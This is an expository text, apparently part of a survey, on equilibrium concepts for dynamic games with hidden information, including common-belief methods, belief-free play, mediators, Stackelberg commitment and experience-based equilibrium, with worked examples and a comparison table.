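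Suppose both players share a prior mean of 10 for the state. Each privately sees the state plus noise, which has the same variance as the state. Each wants to choose a number halfway between the state and the other's number. In equilibrium, a player who sees $y$ chooses $10+(y-10)/3$. A player who sees 16 estimates the state at 13, expects the other to have seen 13 and therefore to choose 11, and so chooses 12. The players' choices are closer to the shared mean than their estimates of the state are, because the mean helps them predict each other.

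Gupta and colleagues prove that there is exactly one equilibrium based on common beliefs if the players do not react too strongly to each other at any stage. In the example, each player moves by half of any change in the other's number, so the product of their reactions is 1/4, which meets the requirement that it be below 1. The general condition is a matrix version of this. Each player's action is then a linear function of their information plus a constant, and solving a sequence of linear equations is enough to find it.

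The equilibrium is unique only within its class. One two-stage game has a continuum of Nash equilibria, and the method cannot find most of them. If the condition on reactions fails, an equilibrium based on common beliefs may still exist, but it need not be unique.

### When actions reveal the type

*Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis, 2015) and *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games* (Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos, 2015) extend the method to beliefs that depend on strategies. In both, each player sees their own type, everybody sees all the actions, and the types evolve independently given those actions. A player's own type therefore gives no information about anyone else's, and all the other players hold the same belief about that player's type. Both papers look for equilibria in which a player's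 action depends only on their current type and these public beliefs.

Vasal and colleagues show that such strategies can reproduce the expected payoffs of any other combination of strategies. But when the original strategies form an equilibrium, the new ones may not, because each player's new strategy depends on every player's old one. One player's deviation from the new strategies may therefore have an effect that no single player could have produced by deviating from the old ones.

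The difficulty is how to update the belief when a player deviates. Vasal and colleagues always update it with the predicted rule $\tilde\gamma$, even for a player who is considering a different one. If $x$ is player $i$'s type, $x'$ the next type and $a$ the actions that everyone sees, the prediction has to satisfy

$$\tilde\gamma^i(\cdot\mid x)\in\arg\max_{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[g^i+V^i_{t+1}\big(F(\pi,\tilde\gamma,a),\,x'\big)\;\Big|\;x\Big],$$

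where $\gamma$ is the probability distribution from which player $i$ draws an action. The prediction appears on both sides. It must be a best choice for the player, given that everyone interprets the player's actions on the assumption that it is the rule in use. If $\gamma$ replaced $\tilde\gamma^i$ inside $F$, the player could change the others' interpretation by privately changing plans, which is impossible.

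Their algorithm first works backwards from the last stage, solving this equation for every possible belief. It then works forwards from the prior, using the rule for the current belief to compute the next belief. This calculation can produce every equilibrium of this form, and whenever it succeeds, the result is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. For discounted games without a last stage, a single equation that does not change over time replaces the backward pass.

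Bayes' rule does not define a belief after an action that the predicted rule never uses. Ouyang and colleagues therefore compute a second belief, using only the known laws of chance and treating the observed actions as if the players had fixed them in advance. Any type history with zero probability under this second belief is physically impossible, so the players must also give it zero probability. They may otherwise choose the belief freely, and different choices can lead to different equilibria.

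### A fixed point that may not exist

The equation above does not describe an ordinary one-stage game, and it may have no solution. It has none in the two-stage version of game A from the section on algorithms, even though both players see every action. In that game, the informed player earns 1 from Top against Left if the type is red, and 1 from Bottom against Right if it is blue. In every equilibrium, the informed player plays each row with probability 1/2 at the first stage, whatever the type, so the belief is 1/2 after either row.

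Suppose the uninformed player's second column depended only on that belief. Right would then be equally likely after Top and after Bottom, so the first row would not affect later play. A red type would always choose Top unless the first column was never Left, and a blue type would always choose Bottom unless the first column was never Right. At least one type would therefore not toss the coin, so the game has no equilibrium in which the players use only their own types and the public belief. In every equilibrium of the game, the probability that the second column is Right is exactly 1/2 higher after Top than after Bottom (3/4 against 1/4, for example), even though the belief is the same.

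Standard existence proofs fail here because they need payoffs to vary continuously. At the last stage, the uninformed player picks Right if the belief in red is slightly above 1/2 and Left if it is slightly below. A red type's expected payoff therefore jumps between 0 and 1 as the belief crosses 1/2, and a very small change in the predicted rule can move the belief across that point.

Both 2015 papers prove existence only under further conditions. According to Vasal and colleagues, Ouyang's group established existence in a related oligopoly model for a case in which the firms care only about current profit at equilibrium and their actions signal nothing. *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information* (2018) extends the method to players who keep only a summary of their private information and gives conditions for existence.

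### When nobody sees the actions

If actions are hidden, each player's own past actions become part of their private information. Types that were independent may also become linked, because nobody can separate the effects of different players' actions. In 2023 Ouyang and colleagues adapted the method to this case. At every stage of their model, each player receives a private signal and all players receive a common one. Both signals may depend on the current state and the last actions. The common information is the record of the common signals.

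They first compress the private information. A player may replace their private record with a summary if two conditions hold:

- the player can update the summary from the new signals and their own last action;
- the summary predicts the current state and the other players' summaries as well as the full record does.

In the buyer-supplier game, the common information is the record of claims. The buyer has to remember which batches were faulty, but it can forget which of the sound batches it inspected, since neither side learned anything more about the other from those inspections. The supplier has to remember how hard it worked each month, because its effort affects how many faults the buyer has probably seen. What each side must remember therefore still grows every month.

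A summary can discard information that would be valuable to a team. Suppose each of two players privately sees a random bit, and the state is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they do not. Neither bit alone gives any information about the state, so both players may forget theirs. Together the bits reveal the state, so under the corresponding definition for teams the players must remember them. Ouyang and colleagues accept this loss because they are looking for some equilibrium and do not need to preserve every equilibrium.

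Next they compress the common information into beliefs, one for each player. The belief for player 1 assumes that player 2 follows the predicted strategy and that player 1 has chosen every action with equal probability. Player 1 then combines this belief with their own summary. The result is correct even if player 1 has deviated, because the summary already contains whatever player 1's actions reveal about the rest of the game. Both players can compute both beliefs from the common information, so each knows the other's public belief even when the two differ.

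The calculation then runs backwards as before. At each stage, it must find strategies that form an equilibrium of the one-stage game when everyone uses those same strategies to update beliefs. For any fixed updating rule, the one-stage game has an equilibrium, but its strategies may differ from those used to define the rule, so the equations may have no solution.

The method also works when the players have no common signals. The beliefs then follow a path the players can calculate before the game starts, and any equilibrium the method finds is perfect Bayesian. With common signals, the method guarantees only a Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

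### Alice, Bob and the coin

Their worked example is equivalent to the following game. A coin shows heads or tails with equal probability. Alice sees it and either leaves it alone, which earns her $c$, or turns it over. Bob sees neither the coin nor what Alice does. Both then see a signal of the coin's original side that is right 80% of the time. Bob names a side. If the coin now shows that side, Bob pays Alice 2 for heads or 1 for tails. Bob also pays Alice's $c$, so the game is zero-sum.

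Bob wants to name the side that is not showing. Naming heads costs him twice as much as naming tails when he gets it wrong, so he names heads if he believes in heads with probability below 1/3, and tails if he believes in it with probability above 1/3. At exactly 1/3 he is indifferent. The paper proves that an equilibrium based on Bob's belief exists if $c$ is above 24. That case is easy, because Alice can never win more than 2 from Bob and always leaves the coin alone. Solving the game directly gives an equilibrium for smaller values too:

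| Value of $c$ | Chance that Alice turns tails over | Chance that Alice turns heads over | Bob's belief in heads after signal "tails" / "heads" | Chance that Bob names heads after signal "tails" / "heads" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 / 1/3 | 1/2 / 1/6 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 / 5/6 | 5/6 / 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/5 / 4/5 | 1 / 0 |

In the last two rows Bob's belief differs after the two signals, so his choice can depend on the belief alone. In the first row his belief is the same after both signals but his choice differs. The reward for leaving the coin encourages Alice to leave either side as it is, so to keep her indifferent in both cases, Bob has to name heads more often when the coin probably started as tails. For every $c$ strictly between 0 and 0.6, the equilibrium is unique and Bob's choice differs in this way, so no equilibrium exists in which he uses only his belief about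 the coin's current side. For $c \geq 0.6$, such an equilibrium exists.

The obstacle comes from the choice of summary. Alice's summary contains only the coin's current side, since the original side no longer affects anyone's payoff. If it also contained the original side, Bob's belief would cover both the original and current sides and would depend on the signal. He could then base his choice on that belief, and the equilibrium in the first row would fit the method.

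Ouyang and colleagues report a general result of this kind by Tang and co-authors (2022), for competing teams whose members share private information after a delay. Actions are visible, each member sees their own type, and the types evolve independently given the actions. If the players compress only their private information, an equilibrium always exists, and the equilibria of this form give the same set of payoffs as all the Bayes-Nash equilibria. If they also compress the common information into a belief, an equilibrium is guaranteed only in some cases. Two-stage game A has an equilibrium of the first kind, in which the uninformed player responds to the first row itself, but none of the second kind.

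## What do belief-free play, mediators and commitment offer instead?

Shared beliefs can fail to describe an equilibrium because the players' replies may have to depend on more than those beliefs. Other approaches change what the players have to work out. In a belief-free equilibrium, their beliefs don't matter. A mediator coordinates their actions from outside the game, and under commitment one player announces a strategy in advance.

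### Optimal whatever the other knows

A belief-free equilibrium is a pair of strategies that remain best replies at every point, even if a player learns the other's type and private history. The players need neither a common prior nor Bayes' rule. For hidden types, *Belief-free Equilibria in Games with Incomplete Information* (Hörner, Lovo and Tomala, 2009) requires the strategies to form a subgame-perfect equilibrium for every possible state, in the game where all players know that state.

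The one-month game between the buyer and the supplier has no such equilibrium. An unreliable supplier's batches are faulty at least 40% of the time, so a buyer who knew the supplier was unreliable would always inspect. In such an equilibrium, the buyer would therefore always have to inspect. A reliable supplier would then work hard and have a fault rate of 10%, so a buyer who knew the supplier was reliable would not inspect.

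Game A from the fixed-type section has no belief-free equilibrium either, however long it lasts. If both players knew the type, the uninformed player could always hold the informed player to 0, so both types must earn 0 in any such equilibrium. But if each type tosses a coin between Top and Bottom at every stage, the uninformed player can't tell them apart and must play Left in the same share $f$ of the stages against both. The red type then earns $f/2$ and the blue type $(1-f)/2$, so at least one of them earns 1/4 or more.

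Hörner and colleagues found which payoffs patient players can reach through belief-free play when everyone sees the actions. With one informed and one uninformed player, the conditions are much the same as for a joint plan, except that the uninformed player must earn at least as much against each type as that type could hold them to. A joint plan requires this only on average, at the belief that follows each message.

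Any payoffs strictly inside the set that these conditions define are belief-free equilibrium payoffs if the players are patient enough and the payoffs of the one-stage game are not exceptional. The players repeatedly report their types through their actions. A player who departs from the agreed actions faces a long punishment, and the punishers then receive a small reward for carrying it out.

The added condition rules out some joint plans. For example, the adviser who named the right colour two times in three could keep the client to small bets. That plan is not belief-free, because a client who knew the colour would bet heavily on it. In the game with the stubborn type, the condition guarantees the ordinary type a payoff of 2.25 at every discount rate, whereas in other equilibria that payoff can fall close to 0.75.

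If one of two players knows the type and both know their own payoffs, some payoffs always satisfy the conditions. If payoffs may depend on what the other player knows, only full information on both sides guarantees this for every game. A further problem with three or more players is that two conflicting reports show that somebody lied but not who. In one example, player 3 knows which of three states is true, and players 1 and 2 can each recognise a different one. Any play that punishes player 1 for a false report rewards player 3 for a different false report, and the same holds for players 2 and 3. To avoid this, players 1 and 2 would each need a payoff of at least 2.25 in the state that neither recognises, but their payoffs there can total at most 4.

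### Private signals without beliefs

When players see only private signals, belief-free play removes the need to guess what the other has seen. In the cooperation game, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. Suppose that each player's signal of the other's action is wrong 10% of the time, and that $\lambda=0.1$.

Each player is either in a rewarding mode and cooperates, or in a punishing mode and defects. Both start by rewarding. A rewarding player who gets the signal "defect" switches to punishing with probability $\alpha$, and a punishing player who gets the signal "cooperate" switches back with the same probability. For strategies of this kind, *Repeated Multimarket Contact with Private Monitoring* (2016) reduces the test for a belief-free equilibrium to finding two values, $V_R$ and $V_P$, which are a player's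 expected payoffs when the opponent is rewarding and punishing, respectively.

Defecting gains 1 at once against either mode. It also raises the chance of the signal "defect" from 0.1 to 0.9, which makes the opponent more likely to be punishing at the next stage. The two actions are equally good if

$$\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,\alpha\,(0.9-0.1)\,(V_R-V_P).$$

The solution is $V_R=1.875$, $V_P=1.125$ and $\alpha\approx0.185$. Every action is then a best reply to either mode, so no player needs to know which mode the other is in.

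This convenience lowers payoffs. If the signals are wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, then $V_R=2-\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which does not depend on patience. With 10% errors, even extremely patient players lose 0.125 each, and with 25% or more the rule doesn't work. Sugaya and Yamamoto attribute such losses to a lack of coordination, since belief-free players don't act on what they could infer about each other.

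A folk theorem gives a stronger result, that sufficiently patient players can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proves this for almost all two-player games with private signals, provided that each player has enough possible signals. The players don't need to communicate or use a public lottery, but their strategies depend on beliefs. Folk theorems hold the quality of the signals fixed while patience grows. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, derive a limit on incentives that depends on both patience and signal quality, so patience may not be enough if the signals are very poor.

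Sugaya and Yamamoto add an unknown state that never changes. Their players divide the game into blocks, and in each block they collect signals about the state, report their conclusions through their actions and then play accordingly. Because the players' signals are correlated, each player can check the other's report statistically. If a report fits the checker's own signals in state 1 but not in state 2, the checker punishes the other player with actions that hurt that player only in state 2. The published version assumes observed actions, and the working paper extends the theorem to unobserved ones.

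This comes close to the general problem of a hidden type and unobserved actions, but the theorem requires signals that reveal the state even if one player tries to prevent it. It doesn't apply to game A, where the uninformed player learns about the type only from the informed player's behaviour, which the informed player can make uninformative.

### Play that rests on a tie

The cooperation rule above works only because players are always exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting. At every stage, a player whose private gain from defecting is 1.01 instead of 1 strictly prefers to defect, and one whose gain is 0.99 strictly prefers to cooperate. Neither responds to signals, so their opponents have no reason to cooperate.

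Barton (2026) proves a general version in *(Ab)using Indifference*. If players' preferences differ slightly and these differences are private, players do not act on private information that affects neither their own payoffs nor their forecasts of what others will do. When the private signals are independent given the actions, this eliminates all belief-free equilibria except trivial ones, which repeat equilibria of the one-stage game regardless of the past.

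The rule is just as sensitive to patience, because $\alpha=0.185$ is correct only for $\lambda=0.1$. A slightly more patient player would always cooperate, and a slightly less patient one would always defect. Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, look for strategies that are exactly optimal for every sufficiently patient player. With independent private signals, the only such strategy in games like this one is permanent defection.

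Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, imagines a large population in which everyone follows such a rule. A newcomer who always defects earns 1.875 against them, as much as they earn against each other. Newcomers earn 1 against each other, but rule-followers earn less than 1 against newcomers because they sometimes cooperate, so defection spreads. Heller proves that in many games, including this one, a sequence of such invasions can overturn every non-trivial belief-free equilibrium.

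The rule also makes the doubtful prediction that players retaliate less often after a bad signal when signals are more accurate. When the error rate falls from 10% to 5%, $\alpha$ falls to 0.139. Heller cites an experiment by Matsushima and others in which people retaliated more severely when signals were more accurate.

One reply is that the strategies are still an epsilon-equilibrium, as Barton suggests reading them, because a player who gains 1.01 from defecting loses at most 0.01 per stage by following the rule anyway. Heller also reports a result by Sugaya and Takahashi that, in general, only belief-free equilibria survive small changes in the signal probabilities. The type-based equilibria of Hörner and colleagues are less exposed to the objection, since players strictly prefer following the agreed plan to departing from it and ties matter only during punishments.

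Players can also avoid ties if their signals are correlated or if they can communicate. *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* (McLean, Obara and Postlewaite, 2023) describes the payoffs that patient players can reach when they communicate and all incentives must be strict by a uniform margin, and gives conditions for a folk theorem. Heller leaves open whether cooperation can be stable with independent signals and no communication.

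### Mediators

In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator privately recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by disobeying. Let $\mu(i,j)$ be the probability that the mediator recommends $i$ to player 1 and $j$ to player 2 in a one-stage game. Player 1 obeys if

$$\sum_j\mu(i,j)\,\big[g^1(i,j)-g^1(i',j)\big]\ge0\quad\text{for all } i \text{ and } i'.$$

These conditions are linear in $\mu$, so linear programming can solve them. A Nash equilibrium also requires $\mu$ to be the product of two independent strategies, which multiplies unknowns together.

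If player 1 has a hidden type, the mediator can ask for it. In a communication equilibrium, both honest reports and obedience must be optimal. Let $\mu(i,j\mid k)$ be the probability of recommending $i$ and $j$ after the report $k$. Type $k$ must not gain by making a false report $k'$ and then replacing each recommendation $i$ with some other action $d(i)$:

$$\sum_{i,j}\mu(i,j\mid k)\,g^1(k,i,j)\ge\sum_{i,j}\mu(i,j\mid k')\,g^1(k,d(i),j).$$

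For player 2 the condition is

$$\sum_{k,i}p^k\mu(i,j\mid k)\,\big[g^2(k,i,j)-g^2(k,i,j')\big]\ge0\quad\text{for all } j \text{ and } j'.$$

Player 2's belief about the type after a mediator's recommendation is proportional to $p^k\mu$, so it adds no unknown and the conditions stay linear. At least for one stage, this removes the circular dependence between beliefs and strategies. Forges and Myerson showed in 1986 that such a mediator can reproduce the outcome of any other form of communication. Every Bayes-Nash equilibrium is also a communication equilibrium, so a communication equilibrium always exists in finite games.

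In games with many stages, the mediator may send messages to the players only once or before every stage, and may or may not receive messages from them. In *Communication Equilibria in Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, Forges proved that several of these arrangements have the same equilibrium payoffs when the game is infinitely repeated and only one of its two players knows the type.

With a mediator, every finite stochastic game with a visible state has a uniform equilibrium payoff. Solan and Vieille proved in *Correlated Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that the mediator can base each message on earlier messages alone, without watching the game.

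*Correlated Equilibrium, Public Signalling and Absorbing Games* (Solan and Vohra, 1999) shows how this can work in a three-player game by Flesch and others. Any player can end the game by quitting. A player who quits alone gets 1, one of the others gets 3 and the third gets 0. If nobody ever quits, all get 0. The mediator picks a player at random and tells them to quit immediately, which gives everyone 4/3 on average. The chosen player obeys, since 1 is better than 0. The others wait, since they expect 1.5 from waiting and 0.5 from quitting as well.

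If some players received 2 per stage from continuing, a player chosen to quit might prefer to stay. The mediator then gives each of the three players a secret quitting date. The chosen player's date is the earliest, followed by that of a player whose quitting would punish the chosen player. The third player's date comes shortly after the punisher's, so these two can rarely tell which of them is the punisher.

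Solan (2000), in *Rationality and Extensive Form Correlated Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, characterises all the payoffs that such mediators can achieve when past play is public. Up to arbitrarily small errors, they are the payoffs from which no player would gain by deviating at any moment if the harshest possible punishment followed at once. The mediator reveals the previous stage's recommendations to everyone, so the players can see immediately who disobeyed, but it may not be in their interest to carry out the punishment.

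According to Solan, players without a trustworthy mediator can replace it with private messages to each other if there are at least four of them and the number of actions is finite. Two players have no general substitute for a mediator, although their private histories can coordinate them to some extent. Even with a mediator, a game with a hidden state may have no uniform equilibrium, as the 13-state game with jumping payoffs showed.

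Gan and Majumdar compute the best correlated equilibrium of a discounted game. Their value-set iteration keeps, for every state, a set of payoffs that a mediator might deliver from there. The sets start too large, and each round removes payoffs that need promises outside the current sets. Let $\varepsilon$ be the accepted shortfall from the best payoff, $\delta$ the tolerated gain from disobedience, and $n$ the number of players receiving recommendations. The running time is polynomial in the size of the game and in $1/(\varepsilon\delta\lambda)^{n+1}$. If no gain from disobedience is allowed, even coming within a constant factor of the best payoff is NP-hard.

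The method assumes that everyone learns the complete history after each stage, so it covers neither hidden types nor unseen actions. When players have lasting private information, finding the best equilibrium of this kind is NP-hard, even with two players and a game given as a full tree. Finding any one of them takes time polynomial in the size of the tree.

### Commitment

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, announces a strategy and cannot change it, and the other, the follower, chooses a best response. The follower updates beliefs using the leader's actual strategy, so its predictions must be consistent with the leader's behaviour.

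In the one-month game, the buyer earns 2 in equilibrium, because the risk of a fault is 25%. If the buyer announces that it will inspect with a probability just above one third, both types of supplier work hard, the risk falls to 22%, and the buyer earns 2.38. The reliable supplier earns the same as before, about 8.67. But the announcement must bind the buyer, because once the supplier is working hard, the buyer would earn 2.48 by skipping the inspection and only 2.18 by carrying it out.

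Commitment is realistic when a contract or computer program fixes the leader's strategy, or when the follower has watched the leader long enough to know how often it takes each action. It is doubtful when the leader can secretly deviate, as a buyer can if its inspections leave no trace.

A reputation can partly replace commitment. In the game with the stubborn type, an ordinary player who could commit to Top would earn 3, because the uninformed player's best reply is Left. According to the formula of Hörner and colleagues, the mere possibility of other types can guarantee the ordinary player at most 2.25 in belief-free equilibria, the value found earlier.

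In recent security models, either the informed or the uninformed player may be the one who commits. *Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games* (Guan, Maity and Tsiotras, 2025) makes the informed player the leader. An attacker crosses a grid using a private, simplified map that forces it to behave the same way everywhere within a region. The defender watches the route, infers the map by Bayes' rule and places a barrier where an attacker using that map would handle it worst. In the resulting perfect Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium, the attacker randomises its route to mislead the defender. The restriction on behaviour within regions introduces products of unknowns, so the problem is a bilinear program, which is generally harder to solve than a linear one. The restriction also means that the attacker may do worse by announcing its strategy, which normally does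 no harm in zero-sum games.

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) studies a game with hidden actions. A defender places a limited number of detectors in a computer network without knowing where the intruder is. No alert arrives before the next placement, so the defender treats every location except the targets as equally likely. The attacker may know the exact placement, perhaps through a leak or an insider, may have estimated it from past frequencies after observing the network for some time, or may know nothing about it. Being observed hurts the defender, who is the leader in this game, because it uses a fixed placement rather than a random one. If the attacker relies on past frequencies, the defender loses less by managing the frequencies that the attacker sees.

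As Conitzer's open problem showed, the best commitment can be easier or harder to compute than an equilibrium.

### Learning from experience, or guessing

Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes proposed experience-based equilibrium in 2012 to study industries whose firms have private information. Each firm chooses the action with the highest estimated value given what it knows. In situations that keep recurring, these estimates must match the firm's actual average results. The concept restricts estimates for other situations much less, so there may be many equilibria. Firms need no beliefs about their rivals' types, and a computer can find such an equilibrium by simulating firms that learn by trial and error.

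An even simpler approach is to assume that a player who sees nothing expects the other to act at random, as Kouam and Rass do in their third case. That player faces an ordinary planning problem, but the expectation can stay wrong forever. For example, a supplier who assumes that the buyer inspects half the time always works hard. A buyer who knows this and believes the supplier is reliable with probability 0.6 never inspects.

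### The concepts compared

The table covers finite games. "Visible" means that all players see the thing in question.

| Concept | What it gives up | When it exists | Computation | Unseen actions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-Nash, perfect Bayesian and sequential equilibrium | Nothing | Always with discounting or a fixed number of stages | Linear programs if zero-sum, PPAD-hard or worse otherwise; strategies can be exponentially long | Yes |
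| Stationary equilibrium | Memory | Always with discounting and a visible state | PPAD-complete for two players | Yes, if the state is visible |
| Uniform value or equilibrium | Early stages and small gains | One fixed type: always if zero-sum, otherwise if actions are visible and for many signalling rules. Changing hidden state: not always | A formula for zero-sum games with one fixed type; no general algorithm | Yes |
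| Equilibrium based on common information | Replies that need more than shared beliefs and private summaries | Always if beliefs don't depend on strategies, otherwise not guaranteed | Stage by stage, but there may be very many beliefs | Yes |
| Belief-free equilibrium | Any use of beliefs, and often efficiency | Without a type always, though perhaps only a trivial one; with a type, depends on payoffs and information | Often a few equations or inequalities | Yes, but the main theorem for types assumes visible actions |
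| Correlated equilibrium | Independence from a mediator | Always with discounting; uniform version if state and actions are visible | Some equilibrium: polynomial in the game tree. The best: NP-hard with private information | Yes |
| Communication equilibrium | The same, and the mediator must hear reports | Whenever a Bayes-Nash equilibrium does | Linear program for one stage | Yes |
| Stackelberg equilibrium | The leader's freedom to change plans | Always with a fixed number of stages, if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour | From a linear program to NP-hard | Yes |
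| Experience-based equilibrium | Accuracy about situations that don't recur | Usually checked case by case | Simulated learning | Yes |
| Blind play against an assumed random opponent | Correct predictions | Always with discounting or a fixed number of stages | A planning problem for one player | Yes |
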